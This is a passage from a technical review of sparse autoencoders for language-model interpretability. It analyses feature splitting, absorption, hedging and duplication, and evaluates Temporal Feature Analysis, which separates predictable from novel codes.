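Suppose the surface is a dome. For a given set of active latents, the decoder can only reach points on a flat piece of space, which is a line for one latent and a plane for two. An SAE with two latents per point can therefore follow the dome only by cutting it into flat patches, like the mirrors on a disco ball, each with its own pair of latents. Nearby points on opposite sides of a boundary between patches may have no latents in common. With one latent per point, as in the proposition, each piece is only a line. Lines are too thin to cover even a flat surface, so the SAE has to break the dome into many narrow strips.

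When a concept persists across tokens, a gradual change in the text could look like a series of jumps in the code. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a dialogue in which a speaker goes through the days of a week. If the model's activations move smoothly along a path as the week goes on, the SAE may split that path among unrelated latents, and someone reading the code would not see the path.

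Neither the proposition nor its proof involves time. "Nearby" means close together in the space of activations, which two tokens from different books can be. Time matters only if longer contexts raise $m(x)$ above the budget, and the measured growth in dimension doesn't establish that. The estimate reflects how many directions the activations of many texts spread over in total, while $m(x)$ is the number of directions available at a single point. For example, a thin wire that winds through 100 perpendicular directions could have an estimated dimension near 100, but $m(x)$ is 1 everywhere on it because the only way to move along the wire is forwards or backwards.

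The proposition also depends on requiring low error. A patch that is small compared with the tolerated error doesn't need to be split, whatever its dimension, because a single point in the middle would reconstruct the whole patch well enough. SAEs that leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained, as those of Lubana and colleagues do, might therefore not need to split even fairly large patches. The main text also states the proposition too broadly. It includes the case where $K$ equals $m(x)$, but the proof covers only smaller $K$, and equality doesn't always force a switch. For example, two latents can cover a flat two-dimensional patch without switching if every point in it is a positive combination of their directions. Lubana and colleagues left the proposition out of the conference version but kept the claim that a budget fixed over time can make SAEs miss temporal structure.

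### Reordering the tokens

A token-level loss is a sum with one term per token, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove this for vision models, where the activations belong to image patches instead of tokens. The loss is exactly the same for a coherent picture as for one whose patches have been shuffled along with their codes.

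The same algebra applies to text, and it has a consequence for lasting concepts. This next step is an inference from the algebra, not a published finding. Suppose someone runs a language model over a large corpus, stores every activation and then puts all of them in random order, so that no concept lasts longer than chance would allow. Every possible dictionary has the same loss on the scrambled data as on the original, so the best dictionary is also the same. If it has split or duplicated latents, it would have them in the scrambled data too, where nothing lasts. (Training doesn't always find the best dictionary, and the order of the data can affect where it ends up, but researchers usually shuffle their activations anyway.)

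So persistence can affect the best dictionary only by changing what each activation contains. It could add more concepts to each activation, so that they compete for the budget, or make certain concepts appear together, as "biology" and "cell" do. Both could cause real problems, but concepts that don't persist can have the same effects. For example, "country" and "starts with C" occur together at "Canada" and are both gone by the next word.

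A loss that compares tokens can still repair faults that persistence didn't cause. Suppose an activation has a biology component of length 3 and a noun component of length 4, at right angles. A dictionary with a separate latent for each component needs two active latents, with values that sum to 7. A dictionary with a single latent for "noun in a biology text" reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of 5, since $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latent, provided the dictionary has room for all the combinations. With ten topics and ten word classes, that means 100 latents instead of 20.

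This preference does not depend on time. Suppose the next token in the same biology text is a verb, also with a component of length 4. With separate latents, "biology" stays at 3 while "noun" falls from 4 to 0 and "verb" rises from 0 to 4, a total squared change of 32. With combined latents, one falls from 5 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 5, a total of 50. An extra penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, if strong enough, would therefore favour the separate latents. The biology concept, which sparsity had split across combined latents, could then be recovered because it persists from token to token.

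Mencattini and colleagues have evidence from images that such a penalty can help. They attribute the tendency of vision SAE latents to cover only pieces of an object partly to the independence prior. They also point out that, at a fixed budget, the dictionary with the best reconstruction may be one whose latents mix several concepts, a problem unrelated to the patches' positions. Their SAE splits each code into a smooth part, which the loss encourages to match neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than the standard version in 288 of 300 settings, though the test favoured it because the data had the smooth and local structure that the method assumes. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the latents also matched labelled concepts and regions better in all four SAE designs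 they tried, but fine detail was reconstructed somewhat less accurately.

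## Feature splitting, absorption and duplication: what causes them

The main explanations for these faults apply within a single activation. Some concepts imply others or tend to occur with them, dictionaries and sparsity budgets can be too small, and some concepts vary along a curve instead of a single direction. The faults appear in several of the experiments behind these explanations even though the data is artificial and each sample is independent of the last, so no concept persists. Persistence could still make the faults worse in real text, mostly by putting more related concepts into the same activation.

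### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model and comparing their latents. The SAE with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third favoured strings that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers noticed only after decoding them.

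Many latents responded to one common word in one kind of text. One of the dictionaries had over a hundred latents that fired mainly on "the", in different contexts. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while the dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower versions for fields such as machine learning and abstract algebra. Some of these distinctions probably exist in the language model, because the latents affect its predictions differently. The algebra latent makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely as the next word, and a similar latent for physics does the same for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

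Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model stores related concepts in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary covers a whole cluster with one latent, while a larger one can give individual concepts their own latents. Latents also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

Of the kinds of splitting reported, word-in-context splitting seems the most likely to involve persistence, because a context such as mathematical prose can last for pages, while a word such as "the" lasts for one token. Small dictionaries tended to have separate latents for the context and the word, and larger ones had latents for the combination. But this splitting can happen even if the context doesn't persist, because it only requires the context and the word to be in the same activation, as in the earlier example where ten topics and ten word classes became 100 combined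 latents.

A larger dictionary also learns latents that aren't splits of anything in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43%) have directions that don't closely match any in the smaller SAE. The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how much splitting has happened.

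In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting on a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. For each letter, they used sparse probing, adding one latent at a time, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positives that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) For the letter L in one SAE, the second latent added about 0.08 and each further one less than 0.01. One of the first two latents fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital. Sparser SAEs had more splits. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and do what they appear to do.

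Adding latents can't separate every concept, though. In an SAE with the simplest encoder, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a group of latents can isolate a concept in this way only if no other examples lie inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples. If activations for biology texts surrounded those for chemistry texts, no number of latents firing together could pick out biology alone. They expect this to be a particular problem when a narrow concept has to be separated from the rest of a broader one.

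### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered absorption in the same first-letter experiments. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way, and took the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation. They compared it with the best single latent in every public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none of the SAEs matched the probes.

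For example, latent 6510 in layer 3 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, and otherwise seems to represent forms of the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

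The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect above 6 on their scale, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it, the effect almost disappeared. So the model was using the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent to spell the word.

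The proposed cause is that "short" always implies "starts with S". An SAE can represent the word with two latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S", or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent off. Both give the same reconstruction, but the second activates one fewer latent.

They show this for a parent concept with direction $p$ and a child concept with direction $c$, where the child never occurs without the parent. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent has absorbed. The parent's latent keeps the direction $p$, while the child's has the direction $c + \delta p$. When both concepts are present, the parent's latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the child's has the value 1, which gives

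$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $q_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $q_{\text{parent}}$ the probability that only the parent is, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

$$q_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + q_{\text{parent}}$$

This quantity is lowest at $\delta = 1$, which is full absorption. In the toy experiment, both concepts were present in 5% of samples and the parent alone in 20%, so full absorption lowers the quantity from 0.30 to 0.25. The trained SAE did absorb the parent, but it recovered all the concepts correctly when they occurred independently.

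(The proof lets the child's direction become longer than 1, which lowers an L1 penalty by itself. If every direction has length 1, the child's latent needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption. The total for a sample with both concepts then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so absorption still pays.)

The toy experiments also produced partial absorption, where the parent's latent fires weakly instead of staying off. This happened when the parent's strength varied, because a single combined latent can't adjust the two amounts separately. It also happened when the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences. The parent's latent then fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and 0.67 when both were present. A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty but also absorbed the parent, because a latent it doesn't use for one concept can be used for another.

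Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including SAEs they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### The absorption metric

Their absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The candidates are words where the probe gives the right letter but all the main latents for that letter are off. A candidate counts as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect when removed and its direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the spelling information to the position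 where the model gives its answer.

The version in SAEBench works at every layer. Karvonen and colleagues list David Chanin as one of the two people who implemented it. It replaces the removal test with the share of the probe's signal that a latent supplies. If $h$ is the activation, $p_\ell$ the probe's direction for letter $\ell$, and $f_i$ and $d_i$ the value and direction of latent $i$, that share is

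$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot p_\ell)}{h \cdot p_\ell}$$

Under the standard settings listed in *AbsTopK* (2025), an absorbing latent must supply at least 40% of the signal and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a second score for partial absorption, which counts up to three absorbing latents when the main latents supply less than the full signal. Each absorbing latent must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and together they must supply at least 40%.

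The metric can show that an SAE has less absorption in general, but a word's first letter is a property of one token, so the metric doesn't directly test whether the latents for topics, languages or speakers have gaps. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* takes a step toward such a test by extending the metric to families of concepts.

*Time-Aware Feature Selection* (Li and Ren, 2025) introduced Adaptive Temporal Masking, which tracks how important each latent has been during training and tends to switch off the less important ones. "Temporal" here refers to training steps, and the method does not use the order of the text.

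Its results also show how misleading an absorption score can be without the L0 beside it:

| SAE for Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Absorption score | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Temporal Masking | 0.0068 | 3,280 |
| JumpReLU | 0.0114 | 2,666 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.0161 | 8,724 |
| TopK | 0.1402 | 40 |

The TopK SAE's absorption score is about 20 times the new method's, but the new method activates about 80 times as many latents per token, a fifth of its dictionary. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so we would expect much less of it in an SAE that activates so many. The comparison with JumpReLU is fairer, and the gap there is much smaller.

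### Hedging

Even if absorption gets worse in wide dictionaries, narrow ones have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this using an SAE with a single latent and two concepts to represent.

In one version, 30% of the activations contain only the first concept, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. As before, the concepts have length 1 and are at right angles. Ideally the latent would represent only the first concept, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. But if its direction tilts about 17 degrees towards the second concept, the error falls to about 0.07. The tilt adds a little error when the first concept is alone, but removes more when both are present.

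Adding a sparsity penalty didn't stop the latent from mixing in the second concept, because that concept occurs only when the latent is already active. If the two concepts tend not to occur together, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the second. If they are positively correlated but can each occur alone, a strong enough penalty prevents the mixing. When the SAE had one latent for each concept, it learned both correlated concepts correctly.

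| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What training gains | Fewer or weaker active latents | Lower reconstruction error |
| Relationship between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Which concepts have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Gets worse with | A larger dictionary | A smaller dictionary |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent's direction included part of a concept that now had its own latent, training should remove that part. Their hedging score is how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions on average, minus how far they moved along 64 random directions. For Gemma-2-2B, the score was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at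 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

One added latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an attribute in the same kind of link, lost the most of the new latent's direction. A style sheet is one of several things that "rel" can describe, so the "rel" latent looks like a parent that had the child's direction mixed into its own and lost part of it when the child got a separate latent.

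Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but make hedging worse. Their early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, so the loss rises when a general latent fails to fire on its concept, which discourages absorption. But a small group of early latents is in effect a narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, and in a toy model, giving the inner reconstruction a quarter of its usual weight made them cancel almost exactly. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested sizes, weighting each size at about 0.75 times the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing and splitting than either a normal Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE. A single weight can't balance the two effects for every concept, so some of each remains.

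### Too small a sparsity budget

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same kind of mixing in SAEs that had enough latents but allowed too few to be active at once. In their smallest example, five concepts each occurred 40% of the time, so two were present on average. An SAE allowed an average of 2 active latents learned all five concepts. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and its latents mixed concepts according to how the concepts were correlated.

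A larger example had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At a budget of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same budget had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean picking the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the budget is below the true number, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Too small a budget affected every latent, while too large a budget still left many of them correct.

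Whether the budget falls or rises during training also affects which concepts an SAE learns. An SAE that started with a budget of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right concepts, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how much the directions in a dictionary overlap, because they overlap more when the same concepts are mixed into many latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rises sharply when fewer than about 200 latents can be active per token. Sparse probing also works best near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that overlap is better for ruling out limits that are clearly too low than for finding the best one.

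This matters for research on persistence because the SAEs that Luo and colleagues studied, and those that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, have about 20 active latents per token. Their dictionaries are half the size, so 200 may not be the right number for them, but 20 is still far lower. Some of what looks like a failure to represent lasting concepts in such SAEs may result from having so few active latents.

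### Concepts that lie along a curve

All the explanations so far assume that each concept is a single direction. Some concepts have many values with a natural order, such as years, temperatures or days of the week, and a language model may arrange these values along a curve or surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls these shapes manifolds and studies how SAEs represent them.

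The days of the week, for example, form a loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. If the loop lies in a flat plane, a small group of latents could represent every day by varying in strength, which is called capture. An SAE can instead shatter the loop, using a separate group of latents for each part of it. The third possibility is dilution, where many overlapping latents are active in different mixtures and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

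They first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, using TopK SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Smaller budgets led to shattering and larger ones to dilution. This complicates the advice to use a bigger budget, because a budget large enough to stop correlated concepts from mixing might also spread a curved concept over redundant latents.

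The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with budgets of 64, 128 and 256, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None represented the shapes compactly. Reconstruction of each shape kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For calendar years, many latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade. For days of the week, different latents were active in different parts of the loop.

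This looks like feature splitting, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues connect it to splitting and redundancy. It can occur without a hierarchy or a passage of text. Changing the year in a single sentence is enough to trace the curve. If a passage does move gradually along such a curve, the code would show the support switching described earlier.

### Duplicates

Duplication seems to have been studied less directly than absorption, and much of the evidence comes from work with another main purpose. Researchers usually look for duplicates by finding each latent's nearest neighbour in the dictionary and measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions. A value close to 1 means the two latents add almost the same thing to the reconstruction.

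*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) used this method to test whether SAEs use many latents to cover a single curved concept. Latents were much more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but only a small fraction had a nearly identical neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with similarity above 0.97, and the ones that still fired were atypical. Near-copies were more common in SAEs for Inception-v1, a vision model.

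*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that, in SAEs for GPT-2 small, a latent for the first position in a text sometimes had a second, weaker version. The latents that fired most often also included pairs with nearly opposite directions, which the researchers suspect are a failure of training.

Duplication can also come from an SAE's design. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and uses only one of them at each token. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that some experts have to learn copies of the same latents, because any division of concepts into groups separates some that occur together. For instance, if the experts specialised in different kinds of words, a topic that occurs with every kind would need a copy of its latent in each expert.

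It is unclear how well similar directions identify duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that similarity between directions is the right measure of redundancy, because two latents with different encoders can still add the same direction to the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that cosine similarity between directions, when above 0.5, closely tracks how similarly the latents fire. But Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that similar directions were a poor guide to which latents belonged to the same curved concept. Looking at which latents tend to fire together, and which tend not to, worked better.

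Comparing latents with their nearest neighbours would miss the kind of duplication that a lasting topic seems most likely to produce. In the earlier example, a biology component has length 3 and a noun or verb component has length 4. The combined latents for "noun in a biology text" and "verb in a biology text" both contain the whole biology component, but their cosine similarity is only $9/25 = 0.36$. A hundred latents could each contain a copy of the topic, and have "biology" in their descriptions, without any two being close to identical.

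### How a lasting topic could add to these faults

None of these experiments depends on a concept lasting beyond one token, but a lasting topic could increase the effects of the same mechanisms. The argument that follows is inferred from the experiments, and the size of any such effect in real SAEs is unknown.

Suppose a biology topic (the parent) holds for 100 tokens, and ten of those tokens are specific words in that topic (the children), such as "chloroplast", that have their own SAE latents. If the topic's latent fires on every token, these concepts take 110 latent activations in total. If the word latents absorb the topic's direction, the topic's latent can stay off at those ten tokens, which reduces the total to 100 with the same reconstruction.

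The saving comes only from the ten tokens where both are present. If the topic lasted for 1,000 tokens with the same ten words, the total would fall from 1,010 to 1,000, so a longer topic wouldn't by itself create more pressure to absorb. It also makes no difference whether the tokens come from one document or a hundred, as we would expect from the earlier result that reordering tokens leaves the best dictionary unchanged.

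Persistence could matter because a topic that lasts occurs with many different words, and a large dictionary may have specific child latents for many of them. If all 100 tokens had a word-in-topic latent, absorption would reduce the total from 200 to 100, and the general topic latent would never need to fire. The topic would then be represented only as part of many narrower latents, much like the hundred-odd latents for "the" in different kinds of text. This fits the finding that wider SAEs have more absorption.

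"Chloroplast" nearly always indicates biology, but most words don't imply a topic so strongly. "Cell" can also refer to a phone or a prison, and "by" can occur in any topic. The toy experiment with 95% co-occurrence suggests that latents for words like "chloroplast" could absorb at least part of the topic. For weaker relationships, hedging is more likely. A topic is slightly correlated with many words, so a narrow SAE might mix a little biology into its latents for "cell", "growth" and "membrane". Topics also tend to exclude each other, which would add negative components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

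Absorption would make a topic latent flicker at different tokens than a threshold does. A threshold turns the latent off where the topic is weak in the activation, perhaps at "by", while absorption turns it off at words like "chloroplast", where the topic is most obvious to a reader. Checking where topic latents turn off in labelled text would therefore help to separate the two causes.

The toy experiments in this section can't measure how much persistence contributes, because their samples have no order. A direct test could use artificial sequences in which a parent concept lasts for 1, 10 or 100 tokens while the mixture of concepts in individual activations stays the same. An ordinary SAE should learn much the same dictionary in all three cases. A second set of sequences could keep the parent's duration fixed and vary how many child concepts occur with it. Absorption should increase with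 the number of children. If absorption also increased with the parent's duration in the first set, the single-token explanation would be incomplete.

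## Temporal Feature Analysis: separating the predictable from the new

An SAE with access to earlier activations wouldn't have to encode a lasting topic again at every token. Lubana and colleagues based Temporal Feature Analysis on this idea. It splits each activation into a part that it can predict from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Only the new part goes through an ordinary SAE, so concepts that continue from earlier in the text need not use up the sparsity budget. nostalgebraist had suggested something similar in 2024, with codes that record only what earlier codes don't contain.

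Lubana and colleagues renamed Temporal Feature Analysis "Temporal SAE" for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The original name avoids confusion with "Temporal Sparse Autoencoders", a different method that Bhalla and colleagues presented at the same conference.

### Two codes and one dictionary

The method approximates each activation as

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable code and $z_{n,t}$ is the novel code. The predictable code comes from an attention layer $f$:

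$$z_{p,t} = f\big(\{\phi(D^\top x_1), \dots, \phi(D^\top x_{t-1})\},\; \phi(D^\top x_t)\big)$$

The vector $D^\top x$ contains an activation's projections onto the dictionary's directions, and $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. The attention layer weights each earlier token by comparing it with the current one. These weights are positive and sum to one, so the predictable code is a weighted average of information from those earlier tokens.

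The method then subtracts the predictable part and encodes what is left with TopK or BatchTopK, written here as $\sigma$:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big)$$

Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z_{n,t})$$

The sparsity term applies only to the novel code. The predictable code can use as many latents as it likes.

Suppose "biology" has a value of 3 at each of three earlier tokens, and "noun" has a value of 4 at just one of them. The attention weights are 0.2 for the noun token and 0.5 and 0.3 for the other two. If the layer takes the weighted average of the values, the predictable code contains 3 for "biology" and 0.8 for "noun". If the current token is another noun in the same text, with 3 for "biology" and 4 for "noun", only 3.2 along the noun direction remains, so the novel code needs one active latent instead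 of two. But if the current token is a verb, the 0.8 for "noun" is an error, and it stays in the reconstruction unless the novel code corrects it.

"Predictable" has a looser meaning here than in forecasting, because the current activation helps determine the attention weights. If a text unexpectedly returns to a subject from 200 tokens ago, the layer can use the current activation to find and average the earlier tokens that discussed it, so the subject still counts as predictable.

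### The remaining independence assumption

An ordinary SAE's objective treats the whole code as independent across tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis assumes this only of the novel code:

$$P(z_{n,1}, \dots, z_{n,T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_{n,t})$$

The total code, $z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}$, can be strongly correlated across tokens because the predictable code, $z_{p,t}$, depends on the past. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume the remainder, $z_{n,t}$, is independent, and that this assumption may be false.

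The idea has precedents in neuroscience. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain continually predicts its input and mainly processes the errors in those predictions. Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, extracts the slowly changing properties of a signal, since these are more likely to reflect stable facts about the world than moment-to-moment variation is. Lubana and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers, who borrowed sparse coding from neuroscience, should now follow that field towards methods that model how signals change.

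### Reconstruction

The researchers trained the method and several ordinary SAEs on activations for one billion tokens of the Pile, taken from around the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained a version with only the attention layer and no novel code. The table gives the share of variance that each one explained:

| | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
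| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| – its predictable part | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| – its novel part | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Attention layer trained alone | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The full method matches the best ordinary SAEs, and its normalized error is also about the same (0.139 on web text, equal to BatchTopK's). The split therefore doesn't noticeably worsen reconstruction, but the result is slightly disappointing as evidence for the independence argument. If lasting concepts were taking up many of an ordinary SAE's active latents, moving them into an unrestricted code should free latents for other things and noticeably improve the fit. Plots in the conference version by Lubana and colleagues show the novel code and a BatchTopK code both using roughly 160 to 260 latents per token on web text, so the lack of improvement doesn't seem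 to be due to the novel code using far fewer latents.

The predictable part makes up 74–81% of the reconstruction's norm, or length, but explains only 11–17% of the variance. A constant component adds to the norm without explaining any variance, so much of the predictable part's norm may come from a component that hardly changes. The equations have no constant offset like the $b_{\text{dec}}$ of an ordinary SAE, and an average over past tokens is well suited to supplying one. Lubana and colleagues describe the 74–81% as in line with their earlier finding that context can explain up to 80% of an activation's variance, but that finding is about variance, not norm.

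A separate problem is that, in all three kinds of text, the full method's predictable part explains less than half of what attention can explain by itself (last row of the table). The rest presumably ends up in the novel code, since the loss doesn't depend on which code reconstructs it. The novel code may therefore include information that the context could have supplied.

### A code without readable latents

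The two codes share a dictionary, but training largely divides it between them. In Gemma-2-2B, about 2,000 latents are used in the predictable code, and the remaining 8,000 or so are used mostly in the novel code. A preliminary version with two separate dictionaries had a slightly lower loss.

The predictable code is dense, with about 2,000 latents active at a typical token, but these latents don't vary independently. The code's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, is only 20–30, compared with 390–410 for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the predictable code could count as simple because it has low rank, even though it isn't sparse.

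Low rank doesn't make the individual latents interpretable, though. If thousands of latents move together in about 25 patterns, the patterns are the natural things to interpret, and finding and labeling them would require another method. The researchers instead study the predictable code as a whole, by measuring which tokens have similar codes. The public demo has the same emphasis. The *fall update* from Neuronpedia, a website where people browse SAE latents and their descriptions, lists a token similarity matrix as the demo's visualization.

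The novel code has readable latents. Lubana and colleagues show examples for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang next to similar latents from *Gemma Scope*. These are selected examples, and the paper gives no score for the code as a whole.

Dividing the dictionary could also duplicate features in a new way. A topic is new when it first appears and predictable a few tokens later. If the two codes mostly use different latents, the topic probably has one representation at first and another as it continues. Tracking it through a passage would then require matching a latent in the novel code with a pattern in the predictable code.

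### Smooth paths through a story

Most of the evidence for the method concerns the shape its codes trace over a text. Lubana and colleagues plotted the codes for children's stories of up to 100 tokens using UMAP, which maps high-dimensional data in a way that tends to keep similar points close together. They then connected the points in reading order.

The predictable code follows a smooth curve through the story, while the codes from ordinary SAEs jump around. In the SAE maps, occurrences of "and" tend to cluster together wherever they come in the story. A standard clustering algorithm groups tokens roughly by event when it uses the predictable code, and by wording when it uses the SAE codes.

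Lubana and colleagues measured the difference using tortuosity, which is lower for straighter paths. In the conference version, they report a tortuosity of 2.8 for the predictable code on one story and at least 86.9 for every SAE. The raw activations have a tortuosity of 76.9, so the language model's own path through the story is nearly as jagged as the TopK SAE's, and most of the jaggedness is already in the activations. The predictable code is smooth because it leaves out much of what changes from token to token.

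Averaging would make the codes drift smoothly for almost any sequence, even one with no topics, events or other lasting concepts. Suppose each activation is a random vector unrelated to the others, and the code at each token is the average of the previous 20 activations. Neighbouring codes share 19 of their 20 vectors, so their expected cosine similarity is about 0.95. At a distance of 10 tokens, it is still about 0.5.

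Temporal Feature Analysis can do more than a running average because its weights on earlier tokens can change with the input. When a new event begins, it could stop attending to the old one, and the code would then change sharply instead of drifting. Sharp changes where events begin would therefore be better evidence that the method tracks events than smoothness, which a running average also produces.

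Lubana and colleagues also trained the attention layer alone. This version still averages the past, and its codes show some event structure, but its paths are less smooth and its clusters less clear than the full method's. So attention to the past doesn't guarantee the smooth result. However, this version has to reconstruct the whole activation, so training pushes it to follow rapid changes that the full method can capture in the novel code. A running average of the raw activations, or of an ordinary SAE's codes, would be a more direct control.

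### Slow and fast parts of the signal

The researchers also separated each story's activations into slow and fast parts with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. Their cutoff corresponds to waves that take 20 tokens to complete a cycle, and it puts about half of the signal's norm in each part. They compared the parts with each code using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the same pairs of tokens are similar in both:

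| | L1 SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Novel code | Predictable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

This is good evidence that the method separates slow information from fast. It doesn't show that the slow part consists of meaningful concepts, since averaging also removes fast waves. It also doesn't show that ordinary SAEs miss the slow part. Their codes are more similar to the fast part, but their similarity to the slow part is 0.35, well above the novel code's 0.19. If an SAE encodes both parts in one list, its code should be moderately similar to each.

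### Event boundaries

To test on text with known event boundaries, Lubana and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 50 stories in which events change suddenly. In one story, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program to average the number of stars counted each night. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the labels looked sensible.

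They subtracted the average code, so that a component shared by all tokens couldn't inflate the similarities, and then compared pairs of tokens. In the predictable code, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. In the novel code and the codes from ordinary SAEs, tokens generally had low similarity to each other.

Subtracting the average addresses the concern about a constant component, but the distance between tokens could still explain some of the similarity. Most stories have fewer than 150 tokens, and two tokens in the same event are usually closer together than two in different events. A running average would make closer tokens more similar regardless of event boundaries. Comparing pairs the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary, would separate the two effects. The stories are also easy cases, because a switch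 from a story to Python changes almost everything about the text.

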